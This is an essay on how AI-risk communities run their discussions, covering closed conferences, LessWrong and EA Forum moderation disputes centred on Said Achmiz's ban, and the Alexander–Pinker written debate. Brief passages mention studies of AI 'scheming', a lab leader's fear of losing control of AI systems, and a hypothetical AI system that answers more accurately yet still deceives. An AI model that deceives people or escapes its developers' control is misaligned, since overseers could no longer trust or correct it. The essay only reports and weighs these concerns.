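A closed meeting also limits who can listen. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought about 80 people to San Juan, Puerto Rico, to discuss the future of AI. The institute kept the event secret until it was over, according to *Slides online from "The Future of AI"*, a LessWrong post. The participants included Elon Musk, Yudkowsky and the founders of DeepMind. Dietterich, who later declined the AI Impacts survey, took part in a panel, so someone sceptical of the survey's approach was willing to discuss the subject at a meeting.

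The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) reports that the organisers kept the press out "to facilitate candid and constructive discussions". They said the meeting was under "Chatham House Rules", which they took to mean that nobody would share a talk or statement without the speaker's permission. The usual Chatham House Rule is less strict and lets participants repeat what they heard as long as they don't reveal who said it. Under the organisers' version, a participant who heard a good argument against their own position would have needed permission to pass it on.

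In *Let's Get Prepared!* (Tegmark, 2015), Max Tegmark, the physicist who led the institute, complained that many journalists seemed unable to write about AI without a picture of a robot with a gun. He wrote that within a day, media had described the open letter associated with the conference as "apocalyptic". He didn't give this as the reason for excluding reporters, but a computer scientist who had seen such headlines might well have spoken more freely with no reporters present.

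Much became public afterwards. Essentially everyone at the conference signed the letter, which called for research to make AI robust and beneficial, and thousands of others signed later, according to Ariel Conn's *2015*, the institute's review of its year. The institute also published a detailed document on research priorities. Musk gave $10 million for a grants programme, which received nearly 300 applications and had awarded $7 million to 37 teams by July. The conference programme links to slides for 13 of the 17 talks, but not for those by Musk or DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis.

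The slides show only what speakers planned to say. An outsider can read the case for an intelligence explosion in them, but can't tell what the panels thought of it or which objections the researchers in the room found strongest. Conn writes that relatively few AI researchers were thinking about safety before the conference. The meeting, the letter and the money may each have helped to change that, and nobody can tell how much keeping the meeting private contributed.

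### The Curve, 2026

The Curve, an annual conference in Berkeley, is invitation-only, according to the organiser's page, the Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve*. The institute selects people to mix views, expertise and influence. Speakers listed for October 2026 included Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who wants to ban recursive self-improvement, and the head of AI policy at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The conference also admits journalists, who apply like everyone else and wear a press badge by default. An individual ticket cost between $450 and $1,200, with discounts for people who couldn't afford it.

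Participants came away with different ideas of what they could repeat. The organiser's page promised a dedicated track under the Chatham House Rule, where speakers could go beyond their public positions, much as Second Thoughts' *The Curve 2025* had the year before. In *The Curve Bends You*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the whole 2026 conference "defaulted to Chatham House" because AI had become such serious business in both Washington and San Francisco. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, Eli Pariser (2026) thought the rule had covered much of the event. A speaker who isn't sure of the rule will probably be as careful as on a public stage, so an organiser should announce the rule at the start of each session.

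Pariser's summary, which the organisers published on their blog, shows how much the rule allows people to publish. He names some speakers, such as Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who thought a minimal form of superintelligence might be five to ten years away. He leaves others unnamed, including the leader of one AI laboratory, who said the Hugging Face incident had substantially increased his fear that companies would lose control of their systems. A friend at a major company told Pariser that the laboratories had control and alignment plans for the next 14 months, but that nobody had a reasonable plan after that.

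If true, this last remark is among the most important things anyone said that weekend. But readers can't tell whether the friend runs a safety team or overheard someone who does, and no reporter can ask the company about it. Anonymity does much less harm to the arguments in Pariser's report, because readers can judge them without knowing who made them. In the debate he describes, one side wanted Congress to pass a law pacing AI development, and the other preferred to make companies liable for harm and require them to share insurance. One debater objected that nobody knows how to price an insurance policy against everyone dying.

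The rule kept Mowshowitz from publishing everything he wanted to, and he asked an AI model to check that he had followed it. He did report the results of anonymous polls of attendees. Most respondents expected an AI to train a better successor by itself within two years. Outsiders can learn something from such polls about the range of opinion at a closed event, without anyone being exposed.

He thought some of the conference's technical discussions were good, but in others he heard the same tired talking points as in earlier years. He attributed this partly to inviting more senior people, who know less about the current state of AI. Some participants had useful information about the future but couldn't share it. The Chatham House Rule protects speakers from being quoted by name, but it doesn't release employees from a promise to keep their company's plans secret.

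The tone at the 2025 conference seems to have been better than in public debate. In Second Thoughts' *A Coalition For The Future*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht reported that few people there made unfair attacks, even about child safety, where they would have been tempting. He wondered how long this care could last while public debate turned to whatever works in a 30-second clip. The organisers had chosen everyone present, so his account can't show how much of the better tone came from the rules and how much from the guest list.

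### What outsiders and newcomers lose

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that AI safety researchers are insular, with their own training programmes, funders and places to publish. Many of them live and work in the same few buildings in the San Francisco area. The article warns that people in such a small community may mistake groupthink for truth, and that a few ideas can come to dominate. It cites the Alignment Forum's membership rules as an example of the field's selectiveness. Transformer is itself close to the field, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also one of the field's largest.

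The article's best evidence concerns research that outsiders could have improved. Specialists in language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability tended to reinvent existing methods because they didn't engage with mainstream academic venues. Another group of researchers compared studies of "scheming" by AI systems with the attempts to teach apes language 50 years ago, when enthusiasts read too much into what they saw. They noted that most of the papers claiming to find scheming came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected powerful AI soon. Neither example proves that an admission rule caused the mistakes. The first complaint is about researchers who stayed away from open venues, which a forum can't fix by admitting more people.

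Insularity also has advantages. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a small research group, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he knew than to vet a stranger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he considers very long for this field. The open academic system also has problems, such as overworked reviewers who have ChatGPT do their reviewing.

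The Alignment Forum's administrator gave a stronger answer, which was that most academic discussion takes place in closed venues, while everything on his forum is public and any researcher can reply to it on LessWrong. This mostly answers the objection that outsiders can't check the work, but members may still hear too few dissenting views, because they decide which replies to promote. A reply they find wrong-headed may stay on LessWrong, where a busy member never sees it.

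This is harder to answer for private meetings. Their organisers can publish summaries, as Pariser did, but he warned that he had seen only a small part of the event and that his interests had shaped what he noticed. Such summaries, like Shah's of his private chat, also rarely show newcomers how people reached their conclusions. They would help more if they included the strongest objection to each main claim and the reply to it, and if someone from each side checked them before publication.

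How an organiser chooses participants probably affects insularity more than how many they admit. The Curve is harder to attend than the Alignment Forum is to read, but its organisers deliberately invite people who disagree, while the forum's members mostly admit people whose work they already like. An organiser worried about groupthink could give some of the existing places to known critics, or let people from a neighbouring field choose a few guests.

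### When each rule is the better choice

Open posting suits a forum that gets few enough contributions for its regular readers to sort, or one that needs objections from people its members don't know. It is also the natural way to start a new forum, where too few posts are a bigger risk than bad ones.

Checking first posts becomes worthwhile once readers have begun to ignore newcomers. Moderators need time to answer quickly and explain each decision in at least a sentence, and they should be able to recognise competence in people who don't share the site's habits. If they can't keep up, the queue will probably put off the busiest experts first.

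Approved membership makes sense if the experts an organiser wants have said they won't join an open forum, as the Alignment Forum's researchers did. Its drawbacks are much smaller when everyone can read the discussion and outsiders have a reliable way to get a reply into it. The organiser should also publish examples of the work that earns membership, and review the standard as the field grows. A LessWrong moderator said that the Alignment Forum dated from a time when nearly everyone in alignment had read the Sequences. The field had since become much bigger, and he half wished researchers had somewhere else to go.

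A closed meeting is better when people would risk a job or a negotiation by speaking openly, or when opponents need to explore a compromise before defending it in public. It is a poor way to settle a factual dispute, because outsiders can't examine the evidence. Before deciding to close a meeting, an organiser can ask the invited speakers what they would say only in private. If they have nothing to add to their public statements, the meeting might as well be open.

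## Moderating criticism in a forum

After deciding whom to admit, organisers must decide how those people may criticise each other. Good authors may leave if there is too little moderation, but too much may protect their mistakes. LessWrong is the most detailed case, because its moderators and their critics have argued about this in public for about eight years, mostly over one commenter. Few of the disputed threads were about AI risk, but the resulting rules apply to everyone who discusses AI there. Nearly all the evidence is testimony from people who had taken a side.

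### Yudkowsky's case for stronger moderators

In *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that good online communities die mainly because they refuse to defend themselves. In his account, a fool joins a pleasant discussion, the best members enjoy it less, and some of them leave. When a moderator finally acts, other members protest about censorship. Yudkowsky thought people accused moderators of abuse more often than it happened, and said he had seen communities die because they trusted their moderators too little. He wanted ordinary readers to help by downvoting.

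The essay's argument applies better to a newcomer who posts nonsense than to a knowledgeable regular whose questions authors can't stand. In 2023, when LessWrong's moderators restricted a user who had been there since 2010, one objector said that defending a forum against invaders was different from disciplining its citizens. Raymond Arnold, one of the moderators, replied that this argument went too far, because it would mean no long-standing member could ever do enough harm to justify a permanent restriction.

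### What each tool is meant to prevent

LessWrong lets authors moderate the comments on their own posts. Under the rules announced in 2018 in *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*, users needed at least 100 karma to moderate their personal blog posts and at least 2,000 to moderate their front-page posts. Authors first had to declare one of three moderation styles. "Easy Going" authors delete only obvious spam and trolling, "Norm Enforcing" authors apply particular rules, and "Reign of Terror" authors delete whatever they find annoying or counterproductive. Authors could delete a comment or a whole thread, with or without a visible trace, and ban a user from one post or from all their posts.

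The moderators wanted to keep authors who would otherwise leave because they had lost control of the discussion under their own work. They also hoped that different authors would try different rules and that the better ones would spread. A commenter suspected a simpler motive: attracting Yudkowsky. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, agreed that this had been a big consideration. Yudkowsky would republish his writing there only if he could delete comments.

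Rate limits, which restrict how often someone can comment, are meant to let critics make their point without keeping an author busy for days. One user objected that the best discussions she knew had about 30 comments per person, so a limit that prevents bad threads would prevent those too. Rate limits also do little about one-word comments such as "Examples?", which people had also complained about.

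A site-wide ban removes a person's votes as well as their comments. Habryka thought this mattered because few people vote deep inside a thread. He believed that by about the third reply, most votes came from moderators and a small group of very active users, so an author could mistake that group's opinion for the whole site's. He admitted this was a guess, because he doesn't look at who voted for what.

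LessWrong and the EA Forum let readers vote separately on a comment's quality and on whether they agree with it. This is meant to stop readers from downvoting a well-argued comment because they dislike its conclusion. It can also help the author of a criticised post, who might otherwise assume that everyone who upvoted a harsh comment agreed with it. In 2023, one EA Forum reader suggested extending agreement votes to posts, so that authors could see when people agreed with them despite the quibbles in the comments.

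Separate votes on quality and agreement work only if voters judge the two separately. During the argument over the 2025 ban, one of the banned user's comments had scores of minus 18 for quality and minus 10 for agreement. He blamed two moderators, whose strong votes counted for ten points each. One moderator said he had downvoted the comment because it was bad and hadn't voted on agreement, which readers couldn't have known from the totals alone.

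### The argument against constant critics

Said Achmiz is the commenter at the centre of these disputes. He is known for asking authors short questions, often to get a term defined or an example given, and for persisting when the answer doesn't satisfy him. He also helped build two sites: GreaterWrong, an alternative way to read LessWrong, and one that hosts Yudkowsky's early essays.

Duncan Sabien, who had published 60 or 70 essays on LessWrong in eight years, argued against this kind of commenting in *Killing Socrates* (2023). He wrote that a critic who only asks questions can win any argument, because he makes everyone else explain themselves and never has to defend a position of his own. In Sabien's view, a community needs one or two such people to point out obvious problems that others won't mention. But if many others copy them, writers find posting less rewarding and go elsewhere.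 The ratio of critics to writers then rises and more writers leave, which is the evaporative cooling that Yudkowsky described in 2007.

Sabien also thought that critics treated half-formed ideas as poison instead of helping to improve them. He contrasted 3,300 words on why part of someone's work is wrong with 3,300 words proposing a replacement. Many authors would like to get the replacement, but that sets a high bar for a reader who has found a real flaw and has no idea how to fix it. One user who also found Achmiz annoying at times pointed out that a forum can only keep him or lose him, because it can't choose to have the same critic with better habits.

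The essay quotes Vaniver, who helped revive LessWrong. Some commenters had wanted to be even harsher so that posts would improve. When Vaniver asked authors what would make them write more, they told him harsh comments were a huge drawback. He noted that the commenter they complained about most didn't write posts himself. This account of the authors' views is second-hand, and Vaniver didn't say how many he asked.

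In the discussion below the essay, Sabien said he used to expect about one essay in four to bring a bad day or two. By 2023 he expected two in three to bring worse trouble, lasting about four days. He said he would already have left, and wouldn't have posted his last five or six essays, if he hadn't been able to ban people from commenting on his posts. This is the clearest testimony that author moderation kept a writer on the site, at least for a time.

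Sabien also said that one commenter was more responsible than anyone else for driving away more than a dozen high-quality authors. He didn't name the commenter there, and he didn't list the authors.

### The ruling of 2023

The moderators had first warned Achmiz about eight years before they banned him. In 2018 Ben Pace, another moderator, gave him an official warning for asking authors to do a lot of explaining while doing little of it himself. Arnold recalled that Achmiz mostly avoided doing this for the next couple of years. In April 2023 an open conflict between Achmiz and Sabien spread over several posts, and Arnold had to rule on both of them.

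He found that they were among the most complained-about users since the site's revival, and possibly the top two. Both obeyed the explicit rules, but each was trying to make LessWrong a different kind of place from the one the moderators wanted. Arnold suspended them until they agreed on a solution with the moderators. Sabien received a warning about how he had escalated the dispute, and later said he felt fairly treated. Arnold limited Achmiz to three comments per post per week, a limit that Habryka says lasted three months.

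Arnold wrote that most of Achmiz's comments were reasonable and good, and that it was valuable to have someone so resistant to intellectual fads. He thought the first comment or two under a post were usually worth having, and that the long arguments that followed did the harm. The rate limit was suited to curbing those arguments. He advised authors who met the same pattern again to downvote, say they wouldn't continue, and move on.

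Arnold also wanted to limit author moderation. Sabien had published a post on the basics of good discussion while at least one prominent opponent couldn't comment on it, and Arnold saw *Killing Socrates* as a thinly veiled attempt to build support against Achmiz, who couldn't reply there. He leaned towards a rule that anyone must be able to comment on a post that tries to change site-wide norms. This exception makes sense on any forum with author moderation, because a proposed rule would also affect people its author would rather not hear from.

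Moderating two people took a lot of work. Arnold's post drew 560 comments. Habryka estimated that the decision took about two and a half weeks of staff time, and he had proposed offering Achmiz between $10,000 and $100,000 to comment less or differently. A small forum wouldn't have the resources for a process like this, however fair it was.

### Habryka's reasons for the ban

In August 2025 Habryka banned Achmiz from LessWrong for three years. *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (Habryka, 2025) begins by conceding that people value LessWrong as a place where bad ideas get torn apart, and that Achmiz did a lot to make it so. Habryka feared that a forum could go wrong in two ways. People might praise each other because honest criticism is risky, as they do on professional networks. Or they might sneer without saying what is wrong, as they do on some hostile forums, so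 that nobody learns anything. He accepted that Achmiz protected LessWrong from the first problem but thought he was pushing it towards the second.

Habryka's main argument was that a critic who asks enough questions can exhaust almost any author, whether or not the post was good. He guessed that a satisfactory answer to a critical comment takes about five times as long to write as the comment. The critic can also stop at any time without embarrassment, while the author usually feels obliged to continue. Nobody has measured the ratio, though it fits what Shah said about feeling obliged to answer comments that didn't help him.

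Habryka also objected that it was hard to tell what Achmiz meant by his questions. Achmiz could ask for a definition in a way that readers took as an accusation, and then say he had only asked a question. Habryka argued that in a mathematics seminar, tone of voice would reveal the intention, and the others would soon lose patience with someone who kept doing this. Forum readers can't hear tone of voice, and new readers who don't know the history arrive all the time.

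From this he drew an argument about deterrence. A punishment deters someone only if its size, multiplied by the probability of being caught, is greater than the gain from the offence. An offence that moderators catch one time in ten therefore needs a punishment more than ten times as large as the gain. Habryka concluded that veiled aggression deserves harsher treatment than open insults, because it is harder to prove. But moderators are also most likely to misjudge someone's intentions when aggression is veiled, so this rule would give the harshest punishments to the people whose guilt was least certain.

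Habryka thought authors couldn't ignore the questions because Achmiz had argued that they shouldn't. Achmiz had written that an author who doesn't answer a simple request for clarification "should be interpreted as ignorant". The moderators had said that authors have no duty to answer, but most authors had never read the thread where they said it. So when a new author saw an upvoted question, they felt that silence would look like defeat.

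The ban came after milder measures. The moderators first asked Achmiz to stop implying that authors owed him a reply, and then encouraged authors to ban him from their own posts. According to Habryka, Achmiz responded that anyone who used such bans did so for bad reasons and deserved social punishment. In 2023 the moderators told him to stop this and let authors moderate as they wished, and they imposed the rate limit. By Habryka's account, he then behaved better for a few months. In July 2025 another author banned him, and Habryka said Achmiz and others called this author a coward.

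Habryka decided the case himself. He had considered appointing independent judges, but he thought good ones would be hard to find and that committees tend to produce decisions that are easy to defend and that nobody feels responsible for. Instead, he promised to wait a few days before banning any established contributor, encourage colleagues to publish their disagreements, and let the accused reply in nearly every case. He also acknowledged that Achmiz's work on the related websites had delayed the ban considerably. Other organisers may make the same allowance for a useful volunteer, but authors will then have to deal with that volunteer's comments for longer.

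### Achmiz's rebuttal

Achmiz replied that Habryka had described a disagreement about how to run a forum as a failure to learn. He said he had never claimed LessWrong had a rule requiring authors to answer, only that they ought to, and that he had argued for his views about author bans without calling for anyone to be punished. In response to the charge that he made others do all the work, he pointed out that he had written more than a dozen further comments, totaling almost 6,000 words, to explain his reasoning in one of the threads Habryka complained about.

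Achmiz also attacked Habryka's comparison with a mathematics seminar, in which a tiresome guest asks questions that are easy to answer. He invited readers to look up every comment in which he had asked for examples and count how often the author could readily supply some. If authors usually couldn't, he argued, then he was finding real gaps. This is a good test and would take little work, but it wouldn't be conclusive, because an author may also fail to answer out of weariness.

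The essayist gwern defended requests for examples in 2023. He thought that asking for them was one of the skills LessWrong lacked most, and that an author who had none should say so. Sabien agreed that such requests were generally good, but objected to people who did little besides ask others to do more work. A moderator who looks at one comment at a time can't see that pattern, and one who punishes the pattern will seem to be punishing an innocent question.

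Achmiz suggested several alternatives to a ban, including explicit rules against particular kinds of comment, areas of the site with different standards of rigour, and a better way for users to ignore each other. In 2023 he had also asked why the moderators didn't just tell all users that they needn't reply to comments. One moderator thought the site could show a short message saying so when someone had repeatedly downvoted and answered the same person in a thread, and Achmiz thought this could work. It would take much less than weeks of staff time, and an organiser could try it before restricting anybody.

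### Documented and asserted departures

Achmiz's most specific challenge was to Habryka's claim that many top authors cited Achmiz as a main reason for not posting or commenting. Achmiz answered that whenever anyone had checked such a claim, it had turned out to be false or exaggerated, and that there were no confirmed examples. Habryka then searched old threads and found a comment in which Sabien told Achmiz that he had kept a particular essay off LessWrong because of him. Achmiz accepted this as one example but doubted that anyone would find a second.

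| Person or group | Evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Sabien | His own public comment that he kept one essay off the site because of Achmiz | A documented decision not to post |
| Benjamin Hoffman, an author who argued at length with Achmiz | Public frustration, though by Habryka's account he said Achmiz wasn't a major reason for leaving | A documented quarrel, but no departure because of it |
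| A commenter | Public statement that Achmiz was one of three people who made the site worse for them | A documented complaint |
| Another commenter | Called Achmiz's manner off-putting in 2023; a year later remembered no new examples | A documented complaint, later softened |
| One experienced user | Arnold's recollection that this user gave Achmiz as the reason for leaving | A departure asserted at second hand |
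| Three or four other experienced users | Arnold's recollection that they took part less, or couldn't have some conversations, partly because of people like Achmiz | Reduced activity asserted at second hand |
| More than a dozen good authors | Sabien's claim, without names | Departures asserted without evidence that others can check |

Even the documented case has more than one cause. At the end of *Killing Socrates*, Sabien told readers that he now published in his newsletter and that he could write only because of paid subscriptions. He might have moved there even if Achmiz had never commented on LessWrong.

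The departures may have happened even though the names are missing, since some people leave quietly and moderators can't publish private complaints. Arnold remembered seven complaints from users with more than 2,000 karma, and LessWrong's public record showed that far more authors had banned Achmiz from their posts than had banned any other user. So it is well established that many authors disliked dealing with him, but it is unknown how many left because of it.

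Habryka said he would have made the same decision without any complaints from top authors, because he had seen the threads himself. By "top author" he meant roughly one of the 50 or 100 active users who, in his judgment, contributed most. Achmiz replied that this made the claim about top authors impossible to check, since only Habryka knew who was on the list. An organiser can avoid this argument by writing down which contributors matter, and why, before any dispute begins.

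Sabien had proposed a better test in 2023, which was for the moderators to ask roughly ten valued former writers how they would have felt if the site had moved a quarter of the way towards the stricter standards he wanted. He predicted that most would have been less likely to leave, and promised to take it seriously if, say, five out of eight disagreed. Another user asked whether the moderators would check for better comments or more active contributors after restricting Achmiz. Habryka's announcement of the ban contains no such figures, only his impression that Achmiz had behaved better for a while.

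### The 2026 defence of Achmiz

Achmiz's friend and collaborator, who has written more than 100 posts on LessWrong, defended him in May 2026. *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* argues that a forum can't force people to improve their arguments unless commenters are free to point out anything wrong, including details the author considers unimportant. On this view, the criticism that makes LessWrong unrewarding for some authors also produces the rigour that some readers admire.

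The essay's author once asked Achmiz to help revise a passage that readers had misunderstood. Achmiz rejected one rewrite after another until the author cut a favourite analogy. The new passage was less engaging but clear. The author thought most friends would have given in sooner. But the author had asked for this criticism by email, which is very different from receiving it unasked in public.

The same essay is most convincing where it discusses the original threads. One of Habryka's main examples was Achmiz's argument with Hoffman, who had claimed that his explanation of yeast taught readers enough to make hard cider from apples. Achmiz cited instructions according to which simple methods give poor results. Habryka presented this as part of a pattern of insinuation and didn't discuss whether Achmiz was right about cider. A moderator who doesn't consider whether a critic is right can't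 tell whether the author was treated unfairly or made a mistake.

The defence's conclusion that misrepresentation can't be a common problem on LessWrong is too strong. It is based on the typical complaint Habryka reported, which doesn't mention misrepresentation. But a few lines later, Habryka did complain about commenters who make extremely confident assumptions about what an author meant and then sneer at them.

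The friend also thought a site-wide ban was unnecessary because authors could already ban Achmiz from their own posts. That would have protected authors who disliked him while letting him comment on other authors' posts. Habryka answered that authors wouldn't use this power if they expected to be attacked for it. The moderators had already tried a narrower measure, telling Achmiz to let authors moderate as they wished, but Habryka said Achmiz later repeated the behavior. Such an instruction also suppresses some legitimate criticism of moderation, though much less than a three-year ban does.

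### Nitpicking on the EA Forum

*Killing Socrates* started a similar argument on the EA Forum in April 2023, when the anonymous user who had more or less stopped posting reposted Sabien's essay there with his permission. One of the top comments at the time was about the correct plural of "Socrates". The user added that for every well-known person who left because of nitpicking, tens or even more than a hundred others probably left silently, but gave no basis for this estimate. If it were right, a handful of known departures would imply hundreds of silent ones.

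The people who replied showed more fear than anger. One frequent commenter said several prominent effective altruists had told him they hated posting on the forum and were scared of the comments. He regretted some of his own comments, including a remark about a well-known philosopher's accent. Another reader felt anxious about posting and usually did so only when a subject stirred strong emotions. If others do the same, a forum will get more posts about scandals and fewer about ordinary research.

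Besides the criticism, the standard of the front-page posts put this reader off. Many were by researchers paid to spend weeks on them, and an amateur's draft looked poor by comparison. The reader liked the forum's habit of thanking authors before disagreeing with them, and its days for publishing unfinished drafts. A draft day changes what readers expect of a post without stopping anyone from criticising it.

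Someone else wanted authors to be able to turn comments off. Readers with important feedback could send it privately or write their own post. This would help anxious authors most, but other readers would never learn about errors pointed out in private. An expert who found the post later would also have to write a whole article to correct one number publicly.

### Wei Dai's objection to author moderation

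Dai, who had once suggested being less critical of new users, became the leading opponent of letting authors moderate their own critics. He argued that it lets authors silence their most effective critics when the authors themselves are most likely to be biased. He didn't trust himself with that power, and had more or less committed to deleting only obvious spam.

His second argument was that banning critics can mislead readers. A post may have no critical comments because nobody found a flaw, or because the author banned the people who would have. Dai had seen posts collect many upvotes, then plummet in score after someone published a good critique. If the author had banned that critic, the score would have stayed high and misled people.

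Dai's experience in cryptography made him doubt that moderators could count on someone else to find the same flaw. Finding a fatal flaw in a new idea in that field can take hundreds of hours, and he needed months or years to find problems in his own theory of decision-making. Few people care enough to study an idea so closely, and those who do may be the critics its author finds unbearable. This objection applies especially strongly to arguments about advanced AI, which are often new and hard to test by experiment.

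After Achmiz's ban, an author who had been arguing with Dai banned him from commenting on the author's posts. Dai didn't blame the author, who had used the system as intended, but the ban felt unfair to him because the author was both a party to the argument and its judge. It also confused him, since he was patient with comments on his own posts and couldn't see what he had done wrong. And he felt alienated from a community that he had thought was full of people like him. Dai added that the moderators probably underestimate this harm because almost no author would ban a moderator.

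Habryka, one of the moderators, answered that a banned critic can still write a separate post, which is more likely to influence the discussion than a reply deep in a thread. He thought authors know best what it is like to deal with a particular person, and have the strongest motive to act. He said he wouldn't use LessWrong himself without the power to ban commenters. Pace, another moderator, was more worried about suppressing criticism, but pointed out that a commenter may have harmed an author in private life. An author who had to make that case to a moderator first might prefer to stop posting.

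Pace's example is hard to answer and justifies at least some bans by authors. Habryka's suggestion about separate posts is weaker. Dai replied that if a ban neither hides nor discourages criticism, it is unclear what the author gains. Writing a separate post also takes longer than writing a comment, and readers of the original may never see it.

One user traced the trouble to LessWrong's mixture of blog and forum. Readers expect the owner of a personal blog to delete whatever he wants, but they expect a forum to have a moderator who isn't part of the argument. LessWrong gives authors a blogger's powers over their posts but shows everyone's posts in one common list, so people who reply may not realise they are in someone's private space.

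Yudkowsky's experience suggests the power was less useful than its designers had hoped. He told Dai that it hadn't brought him back to LessWrong. The comments he most wanted to delete were elaborate misinterpretations that other readers had upvoted, and he didn't expect those readers to sympathise if he removed them. Another user named two discussions in which Yudkowsky seemed to miss his opponents' point at least as badly as they missed his. Habryka agreed about one of them but found the opponent in the other obtuse. The author of a post shouldn't be the sole judge of who misunderstood whom when informed readers can't agree on it.

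Several compromises would leave the criticism where readers can find it. Dai proposed letting authors collapse a comment, which would be marked as hidden by the author but which any reader could still open. Pace suggested a separate section for banned users below the ordinary comments, and a limited budget of bans for each author, with bans on respected users using up more of it. He preferred these to a button that lets an author ignore someone, because everybody else would carry on a conversation that the author couldn't see.

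A public log of deletions and bans is another safeguard. Achmiz proposed this for LessWrong in 2018, the moderators liked the idea, and the site now has one. Habryka later used the log to show how often authors had banned Achmiz. Few readers will check the log while reading a post, so a notice beside the comments would better warn them that someone has been banned from commenting.

### One curt question under three rules

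Suppose an author reports a training method that makes an AI system "more honest". In the experiment, the system answered more factual questions correctly. Someone comments, "Define honest." The comment took one minute to write, and Habryka estimates that a good answer would take five.

The comment points to a serious problem, even though it looks like a nitpick. A system can answer more questions correctly because it has learned more facts, and still be just as prone to deceive people about what it knows. The experiment therefore supports the claim if "honest" means accurate, but the claim may be false if "honest" means not deceiving people. The author hasn't noticed the difference, and the commenter may not have worked it out either.

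Under the first rule, authors moderate their own posts. This author has had a bad week, takes the commenter for another pedant and deletes the comment. The author saves at least five minutes and is more likely to post again, but the post still contains a claim that the experiment didn't support. Later readers see no objection and may trust the result more than they should.

The second rule limits each commenter to three comments per post per week, and the site tells authors that not replying doesn't mean conceding the point. An author who answers all three comments spends 15 minutes that week on the discussion with that commenter, instead of the 100 minutes that 20 exchanges would have taken. If the author leaves a question unanswered, it stays up, but only readers who already suspect a problem will see why it matters. If the author's first two answers are evasive, the critic has only one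 comment left that week to press the point.

Under the third rule, a moderator asks the commenter to explain how they read the word and what depends on it. The commenter spends ten minutes writing that the experiment tests accuracy while the conclusion is about deception. Every reader can then see the flaw, even if the author never replies, and the author can correct the post by changing one word. But a newcomer who is merely confused may give up when asked to explain, and so may an expert who has only a minute. The moderator also has to notice the comment and understand it well enough to ask for the right thing.

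| Rule | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The author may delete the comment | The author keeps control and saves time | The error survives, and readers don't know that anyone questioned it |
| Three comments per person each week, with no duty to reply | The question stays visible and the argument can't go on for days | Most readers may miss the point, and a critic facing evasive answers runs out of comments |
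| The commenter must explain the question | Readers see the flaw, and the work is shared more fairly | Some useful questions never get asked, and moderators have more to do |

For a technical forum on AI risk, the third rule is probably the best place to start, as long as "I can't find any reading that makes this true" counts as an explanation, so that confused but careful readers can take part. A limit on comments makes sense for people who regularly start exhausting threads. The forum could let authors collapse comments but not delete them. An author who still finds one person unbearable could ban them, with a notice of the ban under the post.

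## Choosing between live debate, letters and edited conversation

On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged Steven Pinker on X to a public debate about AI, "anywhere, anytime". He wrote that Pinker had called people like him paranoid and preposterous often enough, and should now defend his position against someone who would push back. Many podcasters and debating societies offered to host before Pinker had replied. Six days later Pinker declined in an open letter. Alexander answered with a letter of his own, and Pinker wrote again in November. An organiser who offered only a live debate would have missed this exchange, which ran for about two months.

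### The duel that moved to paper

Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, called formal debates with an audience vote "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He thought they reduce a complex question to two sides, favour the speaker with the best put-downs, bring out the urge to dominate, and produce a result that depends on who chose to attend. Pinker said he had done only one debate of this kind, though Alexander had called him a veteran of dozens of debates. In that debate, part of Canada's Munk Debates series, he and the writer Matt Ridley faced Malcolm Gladwell and Alain de Botton. Gladwell opened by calling Pinker's hair effeminate. Pinker's side won, which makes his criticism more believable than if he had lost.

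Alexander had also wanted money staked on the result. Pinker approves of bets, but thinks they should be on checkable predictions, not on which speaker wins over a crowd.

The letter made it easier for Pinker to concede points. According to a Chinese news summary, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家*, he admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and hadn't expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. A speaker whose audience will vote in an hour has good reason not to make such admissions.

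Alexander agreed that live debates are confrontational and bad for finding the truth, but said he hadn't proposed one for that purpose. He considered Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable, and wanted to get Pinker on a stage, read his own sentences back to him and ask "Really? Really?" after each one. He was partly joking, but the serious argument is that a famous author can dismiss a group of people in front of a huge audience and then ignore every reply. On a stage, he would have to publicly defend the remark or withdraw it.

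Alexander's letter, which goes through Pinker's record year by year, shows how much of this can be done in writing. In 2022 the two men were part of an argument among several people about GPT-3, which couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and add another. Alexander predicted that later models would get past such failures, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 then did the sum easily. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI systems at the time couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote that he doubted the technology would "improve exponentially".

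The first example is damaging. The second is less so, because a person can doubt that progress will be exponential and still expect plenty of it. Alexander presented it as Pinker making the same mistake for a third time. A reader can compare the quotation with Alexander's interpretation, but a live audience that has just heard "Really?" probably won't. A written challenge can therefore hold an author to his words and make it easier to notice when the challenger exaggerates what they mean.

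A writer can't force anyone to answer, though. The other side can address the easy points and skip the hard ones, whereas a live questioner can ask again. Pinker did answer. His first letter takes about eight minutes to read, and his November reply, which opens with a section headed "Really? Really?", takes 52 by the magazine's estimate. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* (Shapira), the two hosts devoted a segment to whether Pinker owed people a debate. He owed his critics a reply, since he had attacked their views in public, but it is hard to see why he owed them a live debate.

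Opponents can also write to each other for years without reaching the main disagreement. Pinker had already argued about AI with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson when Aaronson announced another round in July 2022. *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022) quotes the announcement: "More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!" On the Alignment Forum's copy of an earlier round, *scott aaronson and steven pinker debate ai scaling*, one admirer of Pinker's books was sad that he had debated the subject for years without showing that he knew about instrumental convergence, the idea that Field asked experts about in his survey. Another admirer thought he might never have read about it, and asked what good introduction someone could send him. In autumn 2026 Shapira and Wright were still discussing Pinker and instrumental convergence.

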